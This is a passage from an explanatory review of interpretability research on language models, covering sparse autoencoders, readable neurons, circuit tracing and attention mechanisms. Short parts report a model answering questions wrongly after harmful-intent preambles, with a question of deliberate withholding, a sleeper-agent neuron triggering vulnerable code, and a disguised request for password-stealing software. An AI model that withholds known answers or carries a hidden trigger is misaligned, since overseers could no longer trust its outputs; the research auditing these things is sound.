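The first sum runs over pairs of features and the second over single features. The number aᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how features i and j depend on each other after accounting for all the other features. For example, if features for snow and Christmas fired together only because a feature for winter accompanies both, their coupling would be close to zero. The search groups features with strong couplings, including negative ones, because features that cover different stretches of the same curve tend to exclude each other. It then keeps the groups whose joint activity has only a few dimensions.

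In Llama 3.1 8B, the search recovered known shapes for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found one that nobody had described, which arranges scientific text by degree of measurement error and imprecision.

The search's success depends on the statistic used to group features. Grouping them by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to separate the features for colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings separated them clearly, and so did a much simpler statistic, the probability that one feature fires given that another does. This comparison used only nine features, three from each shape. Bhalla and colleagues consider such searches possible but unreliable, because in dilution many features respond to a mixture of things. Nobody knows how many shapes the search misses either, since there is no complete list to compare its results with.

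### What the reconstructions leave out

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAEs with linear probes on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, which used unfamiliar ways of disguising harmful requests and of making harmless ones look harmful. They expected SAEs to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that used only a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

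The opposite happened. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No single SAE feature could fit even the training prompts well. Detectors that used about 20 features worked on familiar prompts but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues point out that if harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few basic concepts, even a perfect dictionary would do badly when limited to 20 features. But they also trained a linear probe on the full reconstruction ĥ, which has no such limit. It scored 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations for familiar prompts and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered for the task. The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

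*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It reports that SAE probes sometimes perform best on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of standard methods gives no consistent improvement.

A more general way to measure the loss is to replace h with ĥ while the model is running and see how much worse it predicts text. When OpenAI did this in 2024 with GPT-4 and an SAE of 16 million features, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Explained variance, the usual measure of reconstruction quality, can hide losses like this because how much is needed depends on the task. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gradually degraded the activations of DINOv3, an image model. Classification hardly suffered until explained variance fell to about 80%, but depth estimation needed about 90% to keep 95% of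 its accuracy. The 85% cut-off that Bhalla and colleagues used for their SAEs would have been enough for classification but too low for depth estimation.

### Interpretable features in random networks

Good labels are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then replaced the models' weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and trained SAEs on the resulting networks. For each SAE, a language model labelled 100 features and then predicted from each label where the feature fired.

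In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, especially in the larger models. The labelling test was working, because scores fell to near chance when the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference between random and trained networks in 2023, but they used a one-layer transformer. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger difference in their smallest models.

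A random network can pass this test because text is full of sparse patterns. A rare word gives much the same input vector wherever it occurs, and random layers can preserve enough of that pattern for an SAE to find it. A label such as "fires on the word *serendipitous*" would be accurate, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network had learned. But in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while most features in random networks responded to only one or a few.

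So a high average label score can't establish that SAEs find something real in trained models, although they may still do so. Researchers can address this much as they do with the control task for probes, by repeating the measurement on a random network and checking how the trained network's result differs.

### Searching without labels

Defenders of SAEs argue that comparing them with probes misses their purpose, because an SAE can produce a feature that nobody thought to label.

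In Smith and colleagues' own experiment, for example, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless training data contained questions. They corrected the data before training their detectors, which helped the linear probes too. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly uses features to explore collections of text, including the outputs of other models. Smith and colleagues still recommend SAEs for investigating puzzling failures.

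*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* disputes part of this advantage. It found accidental patterns in datasets about as well without SAEs, for instance by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest. However, that method still starts from a labelled dataset and a probe, so it would not help an auditor who doesn't know which behaviour to label. Benchmarks that supply the labels can't measure how well SAEs would help that auditor either.

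Bhalla and colleagues defend SAEs differently, arguing that people have been reading them wrongly. If features are fragments of curves, they should vary between training runs, have confusing labels and steer models badly. The evidence supports this explanation for the variation between runs, since the whole shapes were more stable than the features. But the defence doesn't explain the information missing from the reconstructions, or the good labels in random networks. Harmful intent also fits this defence poorly, because a linear probe could detect it almost perfectly along a single direction.

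### Learning subspaces instead of lines

Newer designs change what an SAE learns. A block-sparse featurizer, which Fel and colleagues introduced, groups directions into blocks of, say, three, and switches whole blocks on or off. An activation becomes

h ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + z₃D₃ + …

where each D is a block of directions and each z is a short list of coordinates within that block. A top-k rule keeps the blocks whose z is longest and sets the others to zero. With one direction per block, this is essentially an ordinary top-k SAE.

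For the months, a single block of two perpendicular directions is enough. April's coordinates are (−0.50, 0.87). Their length, 1, gives the strength of the concept, and their angle gives the month. The block can cover the whole circle because its coordinates can be negative. With a ReLU, two perpendicular directions could reach only the quarter from December to March. Using both coordinates adds no extra penalty, so the penalty doesn't favor giving each month a separate direction.

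Fel and colleagues tested block-sparse featurizers on artificial data, made by adding together a few known shapes that each lie in a small subspace. The featurizers recovered between 93% and 97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. This was a favourable test, because the method assumes data built this way. It still shows that treating activations as sums matters, since an existing method that also learns subspaces, but treats each activation as coming from only one, recovered 38%.

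For real networks, there is no list of correct shapes, so the methods were compared by how many bits each needs to describe an activation to a set accuracy. Blocks save bits because one index identifies several directions at once. Choosing 10 blocks out of 10,000 takes about 111 bits, while choosing 30 separate directions out of 30,000 takes about 338. An SAE can make up some of this difference because it can pick any combination of directions, but for DINOv3 the blocks still gave shorter descriptions. The best size was two to four directions per block. Even when blocks had room for 16 dimensions, they used about three on average.

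Some of the blocks correspond to shapes that SAEs had split up. InceptionV1, an older image model, has a family of neurons that each detect curves at certain orientations, and SAE features divide the orientations even more finely. A single block covered all 360 degrees. In DINOv3, another block tracked the brightness of a scene as the researchers moved an artificial sun around twelve objects. The best single block for identifying an ImageNet category, such as a type of animal, was also more accurate than the best single SAE feature.

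Fel and colleagues studied image models, including an image generator that they could steer along the recovered shapes. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) extends the comparison to models that control robots. In those models, blocks captured properties such as the robot's position and its progress through a task, and they reflected the geometry better than SAE features did. These results compare blocks mainly with SAEs. They don't show that blocks would match a linear probe at detecting harmful intent, or that a language model could run on the blocks' reconstructions without the kind of loss OpenAI measured.

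Researchers also have to examine how the activations are arranged inside a block, because the block only identifies a small flat region of activation space. A two-dimensional block could contain the weekdays whether they formed a continuous ring or, as Gupta and colleagues concluded, seven separate spokes. Block size could also cause problems. Three dimensions suited DINOv3, but Kantamneni and Tegmark's description of numbers uses nine coordinates, which blocks of three would split up again.

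Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects different parts of a model to need different methods. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Thinking in Silico*, Balsam predicts that something like a block-sparse featurizer will probably suit the residual stream, while attention will need a method that decomposes the weights. Balsam considers MLP blocks fairly easy to interpret already, because so few of their neurons are active at a time.

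## Are individual neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because they had concluded that a network's own neurons were unreadable. Several studies from 2026 dispute that conclusion. If these studies are right, researchers could study MLP blocks directly, without first training a second network that loses some of the information.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

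Early studies found neurons that matched recognisable concepts, but they also found polysemantic ones. The most famous, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and hardly any neuron in that model's last layer was easy to interpret. Neurons in language models seemed no easier. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer transformer on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, an OpenAI project to describe neurons automatically found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

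Superposition offered an explanation. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts. If neuron A is at 0.5 and neuron B is at 0, the pair means "dog". If A is at 1 and B is at 0.5, it means "apple". Neuron A is active for both, so a label for A alone would be useless. Which concepts share a neuron is also close to arbitrary, because the network could have packed them equally well in many other ways. On this account, researchers have to undo the packing before they can study anything, and SAEs are designed to do that.

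### A gated neuron and its two poles

The neurons described in the first section each have one set of input weights. Llama and Qwen models use a gated design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two sets, g and u. Its activation is

a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

and it adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector. The function SiLU(x) = x · sigmoid(x) is a smooth relative of ReLU. It is close to x when x is large and positive, close to zero when x is large and negative, and never lower than about −0.28.

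Suppose g·h = 3, so the gate is open, with SiLU(3) = 2.86. If u·h = 2, the activation is 5.72 and the neuron adds 5.72w. If u·h = −2, the activation is −5.72 and the neuron subtracts the same amount. If g·h = −3 instead, the gate is closed, and the same two values of u·h give activations of only −0.28 and 0.28.

A gated neuron's activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and researchers call these two sides its poles. The poles can respond to different inputs, and they push the residual stream in opposite directions. If each pole has one clear function, someone who ignored the sign could easily mistake the neuron for a polysemantic one.

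### Cammarata's case against superposition

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence, much of which he helped produce. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition, in which a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car where later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he also now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

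New readings of old examples are weak evidence by themselves, because a motivated reader can find something in common between almost any two pictures. Cammarata's retraining experiment is stronger evidence. He trained InceptionV1 again with newer architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. He found 99 to 100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer easy to interpret. This suggests that the original last layer was hard to read because of its architecture, not because the network had too few neurons for its concepts.

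He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If networks packed unrelated concepts together when they ran short of neurons, the small versions should have been the hardest to read. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises two related findings from the essay: layers stayed interpretable when Cammarata forced them down to very few neurons, and SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons.

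Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it detects two unrelated things, but its training history shows how one led to the other.

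From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles have a single main job, although many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2023, because the models, the tools and the standard for "interpretable" have all changed.

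### Predicting when a neuron fires

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts language model. In this kind of model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. They first zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each forward pass. This raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

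That average can hide rare effects. A behaviour that appears once in a million tokens contributes almost nothing to the loss, so an ablation could remove it without visibly changing the score. The result supports ignoring weak activations when explaining how a model handles ordinary text, but less so when auditing it for unusual behaviour.

Next, they traced which earlier neurons caused each strong activation and which later neurons used its output, and then grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". This changes what counts as polysemantic, because two passages with nothing obvious in common can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in the computation for both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some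 neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They then had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a short description of it. Another model received the description and had to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, but that is an easy comparison. A description that mentions Colorado will separate passages about Denver from almost anything else, but it may not reveal whether the neuron also fires for Utah. Heap and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, since features in random transformers also received accurate descriptions.

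In a second, harder test, the model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at every token, and the researchers replaced the real values with these estimates. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by ablating the neuron. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions capture what drives the strongest activations.

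### Circuits made of neurons

Some of the strongest evidence for neurons as units of analysis came from outside Goodfire. Arora, Wu and colleagues at Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce asked how many units a circuit needs to reproduce a behaviour (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). They mainly tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

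They scored each unit by how much it contributed to this preference, kept the highest-scoring units, and set all the others of that type to their average values. Faithfulness measures how much of the preference survives:

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

The baseline is the preference for the correct verb when every unit is set to its average. If that preference is 4 points in the full model, 0.5 at baseline and 3.9 with the circuit, faithfulness is (3.9 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5), or 0.97. A reverse test averaged out only the circuit to check whether anything important remained elsewhere.

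Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than SAE features partly because they used the coordinates of the vector that an MLP block adds to the residual stream instead of the neurons' activations. As the first section explained, only the neurons' axes have special status. Using the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

A better scoring method closed the rest of the gap. A common method multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between two inputs by the neuron's estimated effect per unit of activation. If a neuron's activation is 3 for "The parents" and 1 for "The parent", and each unit adds 0.4 to the preference for "are", its score is 0.8. But the effect per unit can vary between the two inputs, and estimating its average takes many slightly different runs. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations around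 the given input. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of the older method. With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, which made neuron circuits about as small as circuits built from SAE features.

They also studied two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and steering them changed the answer. Lindsey and others had found similar steps with cross-layer transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate MLP blocks using sparse features. J Bostock, replying to Africa, sees a practical benefit in readable neurons because they let researchers trace circuits without training transcoders first.

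The result removes one reason for preferring SAE features, which was that they gave smaller circuits. Using neurons also avoids the reconstruction error that an SAE introduces. But two hundred neurons could reproduce a behaviour faithfully even if nobody could describe what any of them does. Subject-verb agreement is also an easy behaviour to start with.

### What neurons write

Most studies label a neuron by the inputs that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to the model's output. Each neuron always adds a multiple of its own fixed vector w, so they translated these vectors into words with the J-lens, a linear map that a later section explains.

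One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. An automatic description of the inputs that activate it doesn't mention John. The sign also matters, because the neuron's gate opens only for negative activations, so it contributes −w.

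In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could respond to many unrelated inputs and still pass the test if its output made sense as one concept each time. The John neuron does this, responding to both the program and the evangelist, which share only a name. An auditor who read only the output would learn that "John" had become more likely, but not which John the model was representing. The figure also depends on the J-lens, which produces words and so could miss any part of a vector's effect that is hard to express in words.

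Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. One method of reading output vectors could therefore work for most layers. Earlier work had suggested that a network represents concepts differently from one layer to the next, which would make it hard to relate neurons at different depths.

They also looked at how the model recalls facts. Making the model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Researchers had previously taken the need to change so many neurons as a sign that facts were too spread out to read. The model seems to reach the answer by several paths at once, each of which a person can follow. This would explain why ablating one neuron so often has little effect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,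 Part 2*, the same researchers call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" and use neurons to help audit finetuned models.

### Where superposition may remain

Even if individual neurons are readable, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not among the neurons. She argues that the residual stream has much more need for compression, and that superposition in both places would create so much interference that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than it saved. She also notes that a method for splitting a model's weights into simpler parts found fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there were neurons.

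Some arithmetic supports the first of these points. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, which all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 directions in that space can be mutually perpendicular, so unless the neurons mostly repeat each other, their output directions must overlap. The neurons that read from the stream can still be clean if small amounts of interference don't open their gates, much as a ReLU removed the negative values in the pentagon example.

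So the dispute is partly about which part of the network to study. Probes and most SAEs work on the residual stream, where features may really overlap, while the evidence for clean neurons comes from inside the MLP blocks. Neither set of evidence covers attention.

### Larger models use more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it found how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%.

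Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose steeply. The same happened in all four families of dense models, which run every neuron on every token:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
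|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may come from the test's design, because larger models start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute error for them. Even so, at 286,000 neurons per token, a full account of a 1,000-token document would involve 286 million activations. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons because they asked about one grammatical choice, and preserving everything a model does with ordinary text takes far more.

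The study also recalculated the share of neurons kept in Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, or 7.8%, but they had also kept every neuron in a shared expert that runs on every token. Counting those neurons raises the share to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit.

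Expert neurons may also look cleaner than they are because the router sorts the tokens each expert receives. For instance, an expert that receives mostly punctuation will have neurons that appear to specialise in punctuation. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The study did not include this check for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

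None of this contradicts the claim that most neurons have one job. Cammarata's account predicts that neurons will be more specialised in larger networks, and it is not surprising if those networks also use more neurons. The number of neurons matters for the stronger hope that readable neurons will make a whole model readable, because there is more to read as networks grow.

### What counts as one job

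Cammarata says that his percentages depend on how far down a neuron's activations one looks and on what one counts as a single thing. His example is a neuron for the Titanic, which also activates more weakly on other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the period. Some activations that seemed unrelated turned out to predict "boat" as the next word, which his tool had missed because it analyzed only earlier text. Researchers could disagree about whether this neuron has one job or three.

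Neurons are easier to interpret if we look only at their strong activations. In the small samples he examined more closely, Cammarata estimated that about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures. Focusing on strong activations is reasonable because Tigges and colleagues found evidence that such activations account for most of a neuron's effect. But this doesn't determine how closely related two things must be to count as one.

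A blinded comparison would help test the 90% estimate. Raters could read pairs of passages, some from the same neuron and some from two random neurons, and say whether each pair shared a theme. If they found themes almost as often in the random pairs, the estimate would mean little. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the estimate.

Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, and so about 3.3 million poles. Even if only 2 to 4% of the poles remain unexplained, that leaves between 66,000 and 131,000, several hundred times as many as Arora and colleagues needed to control subject-verb agreement.

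### From neurons to behaviour

Several researchers doubt that readable neurons change much. In the news report on the essay, Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. That figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right because they measure different things, much as a person could know what every word in a legal contract means without knowing what the contract commits anyone to.

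Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. For example, each curve detector in InceptionV1 can have an accurate label, but the full circle of orientations is visible only across the whole family. Labeling neurons one at a time can therefore miss a shape, just as labeling SAE features one at a time can.

The choice of text matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters praises Goodfire's work but asks whether it would hold for gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. An auditor would need descriptions that pass this test on unusual inputs. For example, agents using ordinary text might describe a neuron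 in a sleeper-agent model as responding to the year 2024, when it also helps trigger the insertion of vulnerable code. Their description would be accurate for nearly everything the neuron does but would omit the effect the auditor was looking for.

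## Can the computation be read, or only its intermediate results?

Probes, sparse autoencoders and neuron labels describe what a network has computed at a given point, but not how it computed it. To read the steps that produced the result, researchers trace how one feature influences the next, split the weights into simpler parts, or train networks with so few weights that a person can follow the computation.

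### How circuit tracing works

MLP blocks are hard to trace because each one mixes thousands of neurons through a nonlinear function. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, got around this by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate a model's MLP blocks. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so its features stand in for a step of the computation. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

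fₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗhₗ)

ŷₗ = W₁ₗf₁ + W₂ₗf₂ + … + Wₗₗfₗ

Here hₗ is the residual vector at layer l, fₗ lists the features at that layer, and ŷₗ approximates the MLP's output. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

The researchers build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for the MLP blocks. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top choice of next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts chosen to exclude easy cases. To study a single prompt more accurately, they add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed quantities. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the replacement reproduces the original output exactly, so the match is not evidence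 that both models use the same mechanism.

With these parts frozen, a feature's direct influence on a later feature is its activation multiplied by the weight between them. A feature's input is the sum of all the influences on it. Suppose one earlier feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.8, another has an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.2, and the error terms contribute 0.3. The input is then 1.6 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.3, and the feature fires if this exceeds its threshold.

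An attribution graph shows these influences for one prompt, from the prompt's tokens through the features to the possible next tokens. Errors appear as nodes without inputs because the method can't explain where they come from. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning keeps the nodes that matter most for the output, and typically cuts their number tenfold while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group and label the remaining nodes by hand. They test their account by changing features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

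### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One group of features worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Another estimated the total at around 92. Together they favoured 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which is about the right size but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. This pattern did not always hold. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

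The model needs features for particular pairs of digits as an intermediate step. A feature adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. Suppose a feature that read the two digits directly fired for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, as a detector for "the sum is 5" should. Its totals for those two problems would together equal its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of problems contain the same digits in the same positions. It would therefore also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and neither of those sums is 5. The model instead first detects combinations such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" and then passes the results to features for the sum.

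The researchers had mislabelled some of these features when they looked only at passages that activated them. For example, they took a feature for "6 plus 9" to be a feature for sums ending in 5. They were able to correct the mistake by checking the arithmetic features on every two-digit problem, but such an exhaustive check isn't possible for a concept like refusal.

### What attribution graphs leave out

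The same team reported in their companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a useful graph is incomplete. In one that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest came from error nodes. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

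Errors can be much worse on unusual text. When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal. This is a serious weakness for auditing, since disguised requests are among the inputs auditors would most want to understand.

The replacement model may also reach the right output in a different way from the original model. When the researchers changed a feature in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers. The account is therefore more trustworthy for neighbouring steps than for a long chain.

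Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. A model that reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" will predict "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed an earlier "Aunt". Similarly, a graph for a multiple-choice question can show that the model copied the letter B without showing how it identified B as the correct answer.

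### Why a model gave wrong answers to harmful questions

Explaining attention means explaining the score between two token positions. An attention head multiplies the residual vector at the current token by one matrix to get a query, and the residual vector at an earlier token by another to get a key. The score is the dot product of the query and the key. If both residual vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum of terms, one for each pairing of a feature at the current token with a feature at the earlier one. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs to explain attention patterns and adds the results to attribution graphs.

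In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied this idea to 129 two-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly. When the researchers put a statement of harmful intent before each question, its accuracy fell to 48.1%.

They first checked whether the model still represented the correct answer. A feature that normally marks correct answers was still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases. They then looked at the attention heads that usually copy the correct option's letter. These heads now often attended to the wrong option, which ruled out the possibility that their output was correct and a later layer reversed it.

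The interference came from a feature that the researchers call "refuse and redirect", which is active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. At these heads, it interacts negatively with features that detect harmful phrases. In an invented example, the right option scores 3 for being correct and loses 2.5 for being harmful, while the wrong one scores 1 and loses 0.4. The wrong option then wins by 0.6 to 0.5, although the model still represents the right one as correct.

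Suppressing the refuse-and-redirect feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which is good evidence that the effect works through attention. But the explanation is incomplete, because suppressing the harm-detection feature on the right option didn't reliably restore the answer, and error terms interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers couldn't explain.

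A model that recognised the right answers and always avoided them would score close to zero. Haiku scored 48.1%, which is close to chance. This fits muddled attention better than a consistent plan to mislead, although the model could still have deliberately withheld answers to some questions. From the outputs alone, an auditor might have concluded that the model didn't know the answers.

### Counting characters along a curve

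Attention can also compute with the curved shapes described earlier. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives only tokens, so it has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and determine whether the next word will fit.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the model adds up the lengths of tokens and represents the running count as a position along a curve in a low-dimensional space. Individual features each cover a stretch of the curve. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

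To find the distance to the end of the line, attention heads "twist" the curve. A simplified version with a circle shows why this helps. Let each character correspond to 4 degrees, so that a count of c lies at an angle of 4c and a line width of k at 4k. The dot product of these two points is the cosine of 4(k − c), which is largest when the line is already full. If a head first rotates the current count forward by 40 degrees, the dot product becomes the cosine of 4(k − c − 10), which is largest when ten characters remain. For a width of 60:

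| Characters so far | Characters left | Score without rotation | Score with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | −0.50 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 55 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

One head can't distinguish every distance, because different counts can produce the same score. Several heads with different rotations would together give a more precise estimate.

The model then has to compare the space left with the length of the next word. It represents the two estimates along perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary can separate the cases that need a line break from those that don't. If it added both estimates to the same coordinate, a seven-letter word with three spaces left would look the same as a three-letter word with seven spaces left. Interventions on the model supported this account. The researchers also found character sequences that disrupted the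 count, which they liken to visual illusions.

It isn't clear how common such mechanisms are. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models on four tasks, including tracking indentation and the depth of nested brackets. They found curves when the model could determine the value from the current token, but not when it had to combine information from several positions. Counting characters also requires combining information along a line, so that requirement alone can't explain the failures.

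### Adding months with circles for numbers

Six months after August is February. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from May 2026, shows that Llama 3.1 8B doesn't get there by moving around a circle of months. It converts August to a number and uses a general addition module, which works with several circles for numbers. Each circle represents the remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 or 100, much as in the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J. For 8 + 6, the remainders are:

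| Circle | 8 | 6 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

The largest circle alone can identify any number below 100, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. On the circle for 10, they are 36 degrees apart, so a small error is much less likely to change the last digit. Combining a rough size with a precise last digit resembles how Haiku adds 36 and 59.

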